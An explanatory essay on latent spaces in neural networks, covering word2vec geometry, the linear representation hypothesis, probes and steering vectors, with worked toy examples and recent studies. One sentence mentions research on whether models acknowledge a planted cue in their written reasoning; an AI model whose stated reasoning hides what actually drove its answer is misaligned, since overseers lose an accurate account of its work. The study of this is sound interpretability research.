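# Latent Spaces in Neural Networks: How They Represent Concepts and Human Tendencies

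## What a latent space is and how training forms it

A latent space is the collection of internal vectors, or ordered lists of numbers, into which a trained neural network turns its inputs. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic, and training on examples sets its constants, called weights. Given a photograph, a sentence or a record of purchases, each layer computes a new list of numbers from the one before it. Inputs with similar content tend to produce vectors that lie close together, and movement in a certain direction tends to correspond to a change in one property, such as the tense of a verb or the size of an animal. Eric Drexler's 2025 essay *LLMs and Beyond* lists embedding space, feature space, hidden space and activation space among the synonyms and near-synonyms for latent space.

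An embedding is a vector that a system assigns to an item such as a word, a document or a person, while an activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for a particular input. The word "bank" may have a single embedding but produce quite different activations in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

Language networks learn from text that people wrote, so the arrangement of their latent spaces depends on human habits as well as on the world. If English speakers write "she" near "nurse" more often than near "engineer", a network trained on their sentences encodes that imbalance. It may also encode attitudes, moods and differences between kinds of people, and perhaps regularities that no psychologist has described. How much of this a latent space can hold depends on how training forms it.

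### Compression in an autoencoder

The simplest network with a latent space is the autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its own input. An encoder f turns an input x into a code z = f(x), and a decoder g turns the code back into an approximation of the input, g(z). Training adjusts the weights of both halves to reduce the squared error ‖x − g(z)‖², averaged over the examples. It does this by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times.

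If the code is as long as the input, the network can copy the input through unchanged and may learn nothing useful. Designers therefore usually make the middle layer narrower than the input.

Suppose four people take a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test, and their scores, as points above or below average, are (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). The code can hold only one number per person. If that number is the average of the two scores and the decoder outputs it twice, the first person comes back as (1.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The other three people have the same error. If the code instead holds half the difference between the scores, and the decoder outputs that number and its negative, the first person comes back as (0.5, −0.5). The squared error is then 4.5, again the same for everyone. Training will therefore settle on the average, or some rescaled version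 of it. The people who do well on one test also do well on the other, and the average stores that shared pattern in a single number.

This compression loses information. The first two people now have identical codes, although one is better with words and the other with numbers. A narrow code keeps what many examples share and drops what sets a few of them apart, and training decides what to keep solely by reconstruction error. The code may therefore drop a pattern that matters a great deal to people but accounts for little of the error, and use several coordinates for something trivial, such as the lighting in a set of photographs.

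Variational autoencoders, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, encode each input as a small cloud of points (a probability distribution with a mean and a spread) instead of the single point a plain autoencoder produces. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, includes a second term called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This term grows as the clouds differ more from one standard bell-shaped distribution around the origin. It makes the clouds overlap and leave few gaps, so a random point from the standard distribution will usually decode into something plausible. This makes the design suitable for generating new images as well as compressing existing ones.

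Current language models differ from the autoencoder even more. Most are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), look up an embedding for each token and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector at each position using information from earlier positions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the small open model that *It's How You Ask* (2026) examines, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,072 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 2,800 activation vectors from the layers alone. Such a model has no single bottleneck, so any reference to its latent space has to specify the layer and the token. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, accordingly defines it as a "family of hidden-state spaces". The training task is also different. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the loss is the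 negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Training still pushes the network to learn shared patterns, because there are far more possible contexts than the weights could store individually.

### Positions and directions

A vector with two entries can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Most research on latent spaces uses a handful of vector operations, which work the same way with 3,072 entries as with two.

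Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Its formula is a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where the dot product a·b multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. For (2, 1) and (1, 2), the dot product is 4 and both lengths are √5, so the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. For (2, 1) and (4, 2), which point the same way, it is 1. For (2, 1) and (−1, 2), which are perpendicular, it is 0. For vectors that point in opposite directions, it is −1.

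In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosines between random directions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, as *LLMs and Beyond* notes. A cosine of 0.05 is therefore about three standard deviations above the mean, even though it corresponds to an angle only three degrees short of a right angle, which would look like no relation in two dimensions. This calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly over the space, which may not be true of trained vectors.

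The projection of a vector on a direction is how far the vector extends along that direction. It equals the vector's dot product with a vector of length one in that direction. For example, projecting (2, 1) on the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 gives 3/√2, or about 2.12. Projection reduces a vector of many numbers to a single score. Probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from activations, mostly work by choosing a direction and projecting on it. Steering adds a vector along a direction to the activations to change what the network does.

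Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first is the direction in which the vectors' projections have the largest variance, the second has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. For the four test-takers, the first principal component is the diagonal. Each person's squared projection on it is 4.5, out of a squared length of 5, so it accounts for 90% of the variance. The perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 accounts for the other 10%. The autoencoder arrived at the same diagonal for its one-number code because an autoencoder without nonlinear steps finds the subspace of the leading principal components, although its coordinates may be any mixture of them. Nonlinear layers can do better because they can follow a curve, while a principal component has to be straight. Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov showed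 this in 2006 with a deep autoencoder whose 30-number code gave a smaller reconstruction error than the first 30 principal components.

### From word counts to geometry

Unlike test scores, words are not numbers to begin with, and it is less obvious why a space for words should have anything to do with meaning. The usual explanation is that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. This idea, called the distributional hypothesis, goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954. A program with no information about hospitals can still detect that "nurse" and "midwife" occur in similar contexts.

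Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, puts the hypothesis to work. It gives every word w one vector and every context word c another, all random at the start. Then it slides a window along the text and treats each pair of words inside the window as a true pair. For every true pair it also draws k context words at random as false ones. The quantity to maximise for one true pair is

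log σ(w·c) + k · E[log σ(−w·c_N)]

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, c_N is a randomly drawn context word, and E is the average over such draws. Maximising the sum raises the dot products of pairs that occur in the text and lowers those of random pairs.

For a while nobody could say exactly what the resulting vectors were. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked it out by collecting all the terms that involve one particular pair. Write x for the dot product w·c, # for the number of occurrences and |D| for the total number of pairs in the text. The pair turns up #(w,c) times as a true pair, and on average k·#(w)·#(c)/|D| times as a random one. At the maximum the two pressures balance:

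#(w,c) · σ(−x) = k · #(w)·#(c)/|D| · σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals e^x, the solution is

w·c = log( #(w,c)·|D| / (#(w)·#(c)) ) − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, an older measure of association from computational linguistics. It is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would if they occurred independently. PMI is zero when the words occur together as often as expected by chance, positive when they do so more often, and negative when they do so less often. Word2vec therefore factorises a table of PMI values, less a constant, into word vectors and context vectors, without ever building a table of counts.

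A table with four cells is enough to see geometry come out of this. Suppose a text contains the following pairs.

| | she | he |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 80 | 20 |
| engineer | 20 | 80 |

There are 200 pairs, and each of the four words appears in 100 of them. The PMI of "nurse" and "she" is log(80 × 200 / (100 × 100)) = log 1.6, about 0.47. For "nurse" and "he" it is log 0.4, about −0.92. For "engineer", the two values are swapped.

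| | she | he |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| engineer | −0.92 | 0.47 |

Singular value decomposition, a method from linear algebra, splits such a table into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern consists of a weighting of the rows, a weighting of the columns and a strength, called the singular value. Here the strongest pattern weights both the rows and the columns by (1, −1)/√2, and its strength is log 1.6 − log 0.4 = log 4, about 1.39. It gives "nurse" and "she" positive weights and "engineer" and "he" negative ones. The other pattern has a strength of about 0.45 and weights the two nouns equally. Keeping only the strongest pattern leaves each word with one number, 0.83 for "nurse" and "she" and −0.83 for "engineer" and "he". Multiplying a noun's number by a pronoun's gives 0.69 or −0.69, which roughly approximates the table's 0.47 and −0.92.

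The axis forms without anyone labelling anything as male or female, because it is the best one-number summary of these counts, as the average was for the test scores. The shift by log k doesn't change the axis, because subtracting the same constant from every cell alters only the pattern that the nouns share. If the text also contained "midwife" with the same counts as "nurse", the two words would have identical rows and therefore the same point, even if they never appeared together.

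The toy case generalises. Korchinski and colleagues, in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), assume that every word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, each of which separately affects which words occur together. In the symmetric case, the PMI table then has exactly as many meaningful axes as attributes.

The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its own value, and in practice they never do. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) trained 200-dimensional word2vec vectors for 10,000 words on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia. These vectors solved 68% of a standard set of analogies of the type "man is to woman as king is to what?", whereas the 200 strongest axes of the PMI table solved 8.4%, so word2vec does not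 simply keep those axes. The PMI axes do badly because the PMI of word pairs that hardly ever occur falls towards minus infinity, and a least-squares fit uses its dimensions on those pairs.

A slightly different table fixes most of this problem. Each entry is the difference between a pair's observed frequency and the frequency expected by chance, divided by the average of the two. For nurse and engineer this gives 0.46 and −0.86, close to the PMI values, but a pair that never occurs gets −2 and no longer dominates the fit. The strongest axes of this table solved 66.3% of the analogies. The theory behind the table relies on an approximation of word2vec's objective and a particular weighting of word pairs, so the reason to trust it is the close match in the experiments.

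The same theory predicts that the model learns axes one at a time, strongest first, and that the time it takes to learn an axis is roughly inversely proportional to the axis's strength. When the training text is Wikipedia, the words nearest the first axis are names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary", and the axis corresponds to biography. The next axes correspond to government and geography. By the hundredth axis, the nearest words are "il", "northern", "di", "worker" and "laid", and the axis has no clear meaning. Saxe and colleagues had earlier derived a similar order for simple deep networks in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). Those networks learn to separate animals from plants before they learn to separate birds from fish, because the first division explains more of the training data.

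Language models predict the next token from everything before it, which is a richer task than predicting a neighbouring word. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) shows that, under idealised conditions, training still performs a related factorisation. The table being factorised has a row for each word and a column for each context, and each entry records whether that word ever follows that context. The trained vectors line up with the table's strongest axes. A small two-layer transformer separated animals from plants within 20 passes through its training data, and learned finer properties, such as living in water, between passes 40 and 200. The proof assumes at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary and a network that can place each context anywhere. Practical language models have fewer dimensions than that, so the theory applies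 to them only by analogy.

### Why predicting text involves the writer

Text has regularities beyond word pairs. An author's mood, aims and background leave traces throughout a document, and a network can lower its loss by detecting them.

Take restaurant reviews in which half the writers are pleased and half annoyed. After "the waiter was", let a pleased writer put "lovely" nine times in ten and "rude" once, and an annoyed writer the reverse. A network that ignores the writer can do no better than give each word a probability of one half, for an average loss of log 2, or 0.69. If its activations already separate pleased writers from annoyed ones on the strength of earlier sentences, the average loss falls to 0.33. The saving recurs at every word that mood affects. Put generally, the best possible prediction is a weighted average over kinds of author:

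p(next word | text) = Σ_a p(next word | a, text) · p(a | text)

The last factor is an estimate of who is writing. But the formula constrains only the network's output, so it does not guarantee that the activations contain this estimate in a form a researcher could find.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them without labeling who wrote each one. A linear classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for one type of author, it produced that type's propositions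 89% of the time.

Andreas also describes an example with real writers. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of the 4,096 numbers in its state tracked whether a review was favourable, and predicted the simplified ratings with 92% accuracy.

Reviews are written to express a coarse distinction, favourable or unfavourable, but more recent work has examined subtler aims. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied messages whose senders want either recognition for something or an evaluation of it. A linear probe could tell the two apart in six models from four families. It also worked in the base checkpoints, the versions from before the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This suggests that text prediction had already produced the distinction. Three of the six models nevertheless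 failed to act on it by default, for example by critiquing a finished project that someone had shared to have it admired.

*LLMs and Beyond* draws a bolder conclusion from the same reasoning, that predicting human text creates pressure to model "the process of human thought". This claims too much, because a network can lower its loss by using anything that correlates with the next word, whether an insight into the individual writer or a stereotype that holds on average. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) documents six leading language models misjudging the age of authors whose texts run against the stereotype. In ordinary text, formal writing and older authors often go together, so a network that has learned this correlation will predict well across millions of documents and still be wrong about a teenager who writes formally.

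### Two meanings of "latent"

Psychologists used the word "latent" long before anyone trained a network on text, and they meant something else by it. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single unobserved quantity, general intelligence or g, as the reason. In the model that grew out of his work, factor analysis, a person's score on test j is

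score_j = λ_j · g + e_j

where λ_j is the degree to which the test depends on g, and e_j is whatever is peculiar to that test. Nobody observes g. Its existence is a hypothesis, and the hypothesis has consequences that data can contradict. With standardised scores, the correlation between tests j and k has to equal λ_j · λ_k. For any four tests it follows that the correlation of tests 1 and 2 times that of tests 3 and 4 equals the correlation of 1 and 3 times that of 2 and 4. If the products differ by more than chance allows, one common factor is not enough. Psychologists later arrived at the "Big Five" personality traits by factor analysis too.

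The average of the vocabulary and arithmetic scores looks much like g, but it is a different kind of thing, because anyone can compute an average from any two columns of numbers, related or not. The coordinates of a latent space are like the average in this way. Every network has them, whatever its training data, and a researcher with access can read their values directly. They are latent only in the sense that they lie between input and output. In psychology, a latent variable is a supposed property of people that accounts for what they do. A researcher who finds a direction in a network and calls it "extraversion" is moving from the first meaning to the second, and needs separate evidence for that step.

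A hidden cause of the text can sometimes shape the whole latent space. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show this with the time of year in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Language models place the twelve months in a circle. The researchers took a table of how often 25,000 words occur together in Wikipedia, deleted all co-occurrences between months, and recomputed the word vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out May, which has other uses). This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, "beach" appears more with August, and each seasonal word's frequency peaks at its own time of year. The season is a latent variable in the statistical sense, and it affects so much of the vocabulary that deleting 144 cells from the table makes little difference.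 A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The same mathematics should apply to hidden variables other than the season, such as a mood or a social attitude. If the variable shifts the frequencies of many words at once, it should have a strong axis. If it affects only a few words, or affects them inconsistently, its axis will be weak, late to form and hard to tell from noise.

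### Three ways in which a tendency can be inscrutable

People often call latent spaces inscrutable. Applied to human tendencies the word covers three different situations, and they present unequal difficulties.

Yu and colleagues describe the latent space of language models as lacking direct human legibility, because single dimensions do not correspond in any straightforward way to features that people recognise. Even a tendency as familiar as the association between nurses and women cannot be found by reading down a column of 3,072 decimals. The difficulty lies in how the information is encoded. A researcher who already has the concept can gather examples of it, work out the direction in which they differ from other examples, and project activations onto that direction. Sparse autoencoders address the same problem without a concept chosen beforehand, by rewriting an activation as a sum of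 a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

People may also act on a tendency without reporting it. The writers who put "she" next to "nurse" 80 times in 100 may never have expressed an opinion about nurses, and many might sincerely deny having one. Their text records what they did, while a questionnaire would record what they were able and willing to say. The counts don't show why they did it, since a ratio of 80 to 20 may come from an attitude or from the actual share of women among local nurses. *It's How You Ask* shows how such a habit can affect a language model. The study gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct messages that varied in the name at the end and in features of style that are more common among women or among men. Probes could read the gender of the name from the model's activations with at most 72% accuracy, and could read the style much better. The model's replies changed with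 the style but not with the name, even though senders never declare their style and may not notice it.

The hardest regularities to interpret are those nobody has named. Training selects axes that are useful for prediction, and a useful axis need not match a word in any human language. Zhao and Thrampoulidis could not recognise a meaning in most of the single axes in their models. But when they took the five to seven strongest axes together and grouped words by whether they fell on the positive or negative side of each, familiar categories appeared: past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. An axis without a name may therefore cut across several things that have names. It may also be noise, as the hundredth Wikipedia axis seems to be, or a real pattern in how people write and behave that no one has yet described. Researchers cannot tell which of these it is from the geometry alone.

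## Concepts as directions

Most researchers start from a concept that already has a name, such as truthfulness or annoyance, and look for the direction in a network's latent space along which it varies.

### From paired texts to a vector

The usual procedure begins with pairs of texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. A researcher might write a pleased and an annoyed version of the same restaurant review. She runs every text through the model and records the activation at one layer, often at the last token, because only there has the model processed the whole text. The concept's direction is the average activation of the texts with the concept, minus the average of the texts without it:

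v = μ₁ − μ₀

This is the difference-of-means vector, or mean difference for short.

A toy model that reads reviews could have activations with two entries. The second entry is the length of the review, and the first is the same length, with 2 added if the writer is pleased.

| Review | Activation | Score along v | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| long, pleased | (4, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| long, annoyed | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
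| short, pleased | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| short, annoyed | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The pleased reviews average (3, 1) and the annoyed ones (1, 1), so v is (2, 0).

To read the concept in a new text, the researcher projects the text's activation onto v. This measure is imperfect here because length also affects the first entry, so the long annoyed review and the short pleased one both score 2. Training a probe on the labelled examples gives better weights, (1, −1). Subtracting the second entry cancels the effect of length, so every pleased review scores 2 and every annoyed one scores 0.

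To steer, she adds the vector to the activation while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards annoyance. With α = 1, the long annoyed review moves from (2, 2) to (4, 2). This is the activation of the long pleased review, so the later layers process it as if the writer had been pleased. Adding the probe's weights instead moves the short annoyed review from (0, 0) to (1, −1). The probe classifies this as pleased, but the second entry now represents a negative length, which no text would produce. So even with two numbers, the best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for changing it.

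### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The procedure returns a vector for any two sets of text, because two averages nearly always differ. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, so that such vectors correspond to something in the network. The phrase caught on after Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed the idea in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 5 papers that had used it by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. A large share of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it.

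Papers use "the linear representation hypothesis" to mean different things. The strong form is that networks represent every feature they use as a direction. This is false, since language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak form is that networks represent some features as directions. It has plenty of support, but almost nothing could refute it, because a feature represented in some other way wouldn't contradict it.

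In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The concept has a linear representation if the differences within all such pairs point the same way, if a linear probe can measure it, and if adding a vector changes it without changing unrelated concepts. They examined 27 concepts, including plurals, verb forms and translation into French, in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception, the relation between a thing and its parts, had no common direction.

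### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues also proved that the parts of the causal form belong together, and the proof starts from the last step of a language model. Let h(x) be the final activation for a text x, and γ(y) the output vector that the model stores for a word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(h(x)·γ(y)). In a ratio of two probabilities the normalising constant cancels, which leaves

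log( p(queen | x) / p(king | x) ) = h(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference between two word vectors is therefore already a probe. For "queen" minus "king", its dot product with the activation gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king". If the vector for "woman" minus "man" is parallel to this difference, the same direction gives the log-odds for both pairs, up to a scale factor.

Angles between concepts are harder to justify, because the training loss doesn't determine them. Suppose that in some model the direction from male to female is (1, 0) and the direction from English to French is (0, 1), so they are perpendicular. Adding each word vector's second entry to its first changes the French direction to (1, 1) and raises its cosine with the gender direction from 0 to 0.71. A compensating change to the activations restores every dot product between activations and word vectors, so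 the model gives the same probabilities and has the same training loss. An ordinary cosine similarity between the two concepts could therefore differ between equivalent models.

Park and colleagues remove this freedom by demanding that unrelated concepts be perpendicular. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, since one word cannot make both changes. They then assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French reveals nothing about its gender. The assumption leads to a replacement for the dot product, which they call the causal inner product:

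⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the whole vocabulary. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot and more to those in which they vary little. The conditions allow a family of inner products, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among them, so they use the simplest.

The same matrix turns a difference between word vectors into a steering vector. Park and colleagues tried this on the text "Long live the", which the model would normally continue with "king". As they added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" was no longer in the top five. In a separate test, the vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the odds of "King" over "king", as the theory predicts.

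The proofs cover only the last layer, because only there does the model multiply the activation directly by the word vectors. An activation in a middle layer still passes through many nonlinear steps, so the log-odds are not a dot product with it. Lee and colleagues note that the same restriction applies to *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which argues that the usual training loss itself promotes linear structure. Yet in experiments on sentiment, political outlook and truthfulness, probes and steering work best in the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained why linear structure should be clearest in layers the proofs don't cover.

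The reported right angles are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, and rescaling by the covariance can bring them even closer to perpendicular. The exceptions are more informative, because chance would not group concepts by meaning. In Park and colleagues' results, verb forms had clearly non-zero inner products with one another, as did pairs of languages.

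Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude more generally, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, that steering vectors and probe weights are different kinds of object. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates of the activations, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe's weights w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to give the same readings. Although both are lists of numbers of the same length, converting one into the other requires a choice of inner product. Inside an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, the coordinates can be chosen so freely that cosines give no information about what the model computes.

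### Analogies and a board game

The best-known evidence for concept directions predates this theory. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that if they took the word vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", they arrived near "queen". To score such analogies, researchers compute the sum and check whether the nearest word is the right one. Lee and colleagues note that the score depends heavily on the questions. GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, solved 75% of the analogies in one test, but the same type of embedding scored below 30% on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which covers more kinds of relation.

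The scoring rule can also make the embeddings look better than they are. The original tests excluded the words in the question from the possible answers. If subtracting "man" and adding "woman" hardly moves the vector for "king", the nearest word to the result may still be "king". With "king" excluded, "queen" can be the nearest remaining word and be scored as correct.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens, then formed analogies between whole sequences. For example, with three tokens instead of six, the vector for 2 1 7, minus the one for 3 1 0, plus the one for 3 5 0, should give the one for 2 5 7. The nearest sequence was the right one in 99.2% of cases, with the three sequences used in the calculation included among the possible answers. Their explanation is that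 the network stores each token multiplied by a vector for its position and adds up the results. Replacing a 1 with a 5 in second position then makes the same change to the total, whatever the other tokens are.

The example also shows that the simplest version of the hypothesis does not account for order. If an activation were just the sum of a vector for 2, one for 1 and one for 7, the network could not distinguish 2 1 7 from 2 7 1. A language model that only summed word vectors could not distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor". To tell them apart, a model needs something like a direction for the actor as subject. Zhang and McCoy's position-based formula accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the activations of three large language models for sentences of this type.

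How often a relation appears in the training text also affects whether a linear map can capture it. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Jack Merullo and colleagues found a linear map from a model's activation for a country to its activation for the capital. They found no such map for companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often than countries and capitals.

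In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs. Researchers had trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read the state of each square from this model. The probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white disc, but accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer when they were trained to tell whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

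The "mine"/"yours" and black/white descriptions contain the same information if you know whose turn it is, but the conversion between them is not linear. Each disc can be described by a pair of numbers. The first is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the second is +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and white at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). The black and white pairs both average (0, 0), so no straight line can separate them. A researcher who had tested only for black and white might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

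Whether a concept is readable thus depends on how the researcher defines it. This matters for human traits, whose definitions are much less settled than that of a disc's colour. A probe for "introversion" might fail because the network represents something that yields introversion only when combined with other information. Two studies may also use the same name for different concepts. Lee and colleagues point out that "gender" in Park and colleagues' work means the difference between "king" and "queen", while another well-known study looked for gender bias in sentences about asking a nurse a question.

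### Readable but unused

A probe's success can be as misleading as its failure, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few thousand examples, even a random one. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The researcher gives every word a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels, and subtracts its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of its success comes from its ability to memorise.

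Even when a probe does well on a control task, showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested probes for people's year of birth in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model a name followed by "was born in 19" and had it fill in the decade. Then they took the activation for one person, born in the 1920s for example, and replaced its component along the probe's direction with the component from someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its answer should move towards the 1980s.

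A probe fitted by ordinary least squares, which minimises only prediction error, predicted the birth years in its own data more accurately than any alternative. But swapping along its direction left the squared error between the model's answer and the new decade at 13.7, the same as without an intervention. A ridge-regression probe, which also penalises large weights, predicted the birth years less accurately, but swapping along its direction cut the error to 7.1. A direction that Emneby and colleagues optimised for its effect on the answers did only slightly better, at 6.4.

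The reason lies in how a probe distributes its weight. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight is

w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the birth year, s² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty, which is zero for ordinary least squares. Take a component that barely varies, with s² = 0.0001, and has a tiny accidental covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty it gets a weight of 10. A component with variance 4 and a covariance of 1 gets only 0.25. Setting λ/n to 0.1 shrinks the first weight to 0.01 and leaves the second at 0.24. Without the penalty, the probe leans on faint directions that have almost no influence on later layers.

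Testing the birth-year probe on new people would have revealed its flaw, since its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 there. But a flawed probe can still pass this test. Emneby and colleagues also examined a small transformer that had learned to predict sequences from a process with three hidden states. The unpenalised probe recovered the probabilities of those states almost perfectly, even on new sequences, but steering with it had virtually no effect.

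Interventions can also mislead. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) cites evidence that altering part of an activation can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the feature in question. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by copying in a value that a real input had produced, which kept the change within the range the network normally encounters.

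### When steering vectors fail

Many steering methods still reuse a probe's weights as the vector to add. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this worsens steering by building a series of directions that runs from a probe to the mean difference. In the toy model of reviews, their formula gives multiples of (1 + λ, −1). When λ is near zero, the direction is close to the probe's, (1, −1), and as λ grows it turns towards the mean difference, (1, 0). They tested the series on three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and compared all directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

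In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for reading was near the probe end, and the best direction for steering was nearer the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' preference for true over false answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, so how much weaker the probe is at steering depends on the concept. The result agrees with the one from Emneby and colleagues. As the ridge penalty grows, a probe turns towards the direction of covariance with the label, which for a yes-or-no concept is the mean difference.

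The choice of layer can matter even more. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a probe that was over 93% accurate at every layer of the small model Gemma-2-2B, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, did predict success. Billa measured how often this already produced the right next word. Across 24 concepts and five models, the peak rate had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Vectors for continents worked well, while those for odd and even numbers hardly worked.

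In prompts about London, adding a "Paris" vector at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13, the middle layer that practitioners usually choose, changed nothing. A small nonlinear network could extract the information at layer 13, so it was present, but not in a form that the output step could use. A failed steering vector therefore does not prove that a network ignores a concept. Billa's tests had one-word answers, which may favour late layers. A middle-layer vector did work for refusing requests, which is a broader behaviour.

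Some steering failures come from the training texts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the resulting vector. In the toy model, both pairs differ by exactly (2, 0). If the second pair differed by (−1, 2) instead, the average would be (0.5, 1), and adding it would move the first text only a quarter of the way towards its partner. A vector that works on average can still have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual prompts. Braun also found that differently worded training prompts gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally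 well, which makes it hard to say that a behaviour has a single direction.

Reading a concept more accurately from a model's activations does not reliably improve steering. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examined whether models acknowledge a cue planted in the question when they write out their reasoning. Across four kinds of cue on a set of difficult science questions, the steering effect had no relationship with probe accuracy in any model. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) similarly found that models' errors on medical questions were readable from their activations, but adding a fixed vector did not correct them.

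Some steering experiments have succeeded. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), moving from strong negative to strong positive steering along a learned direction for correctness shifted the outputs of Qwen2-7B by 9.1 percentage points, while control directions had no significant effect. All six models tested showed an effect specific to the learned direction.

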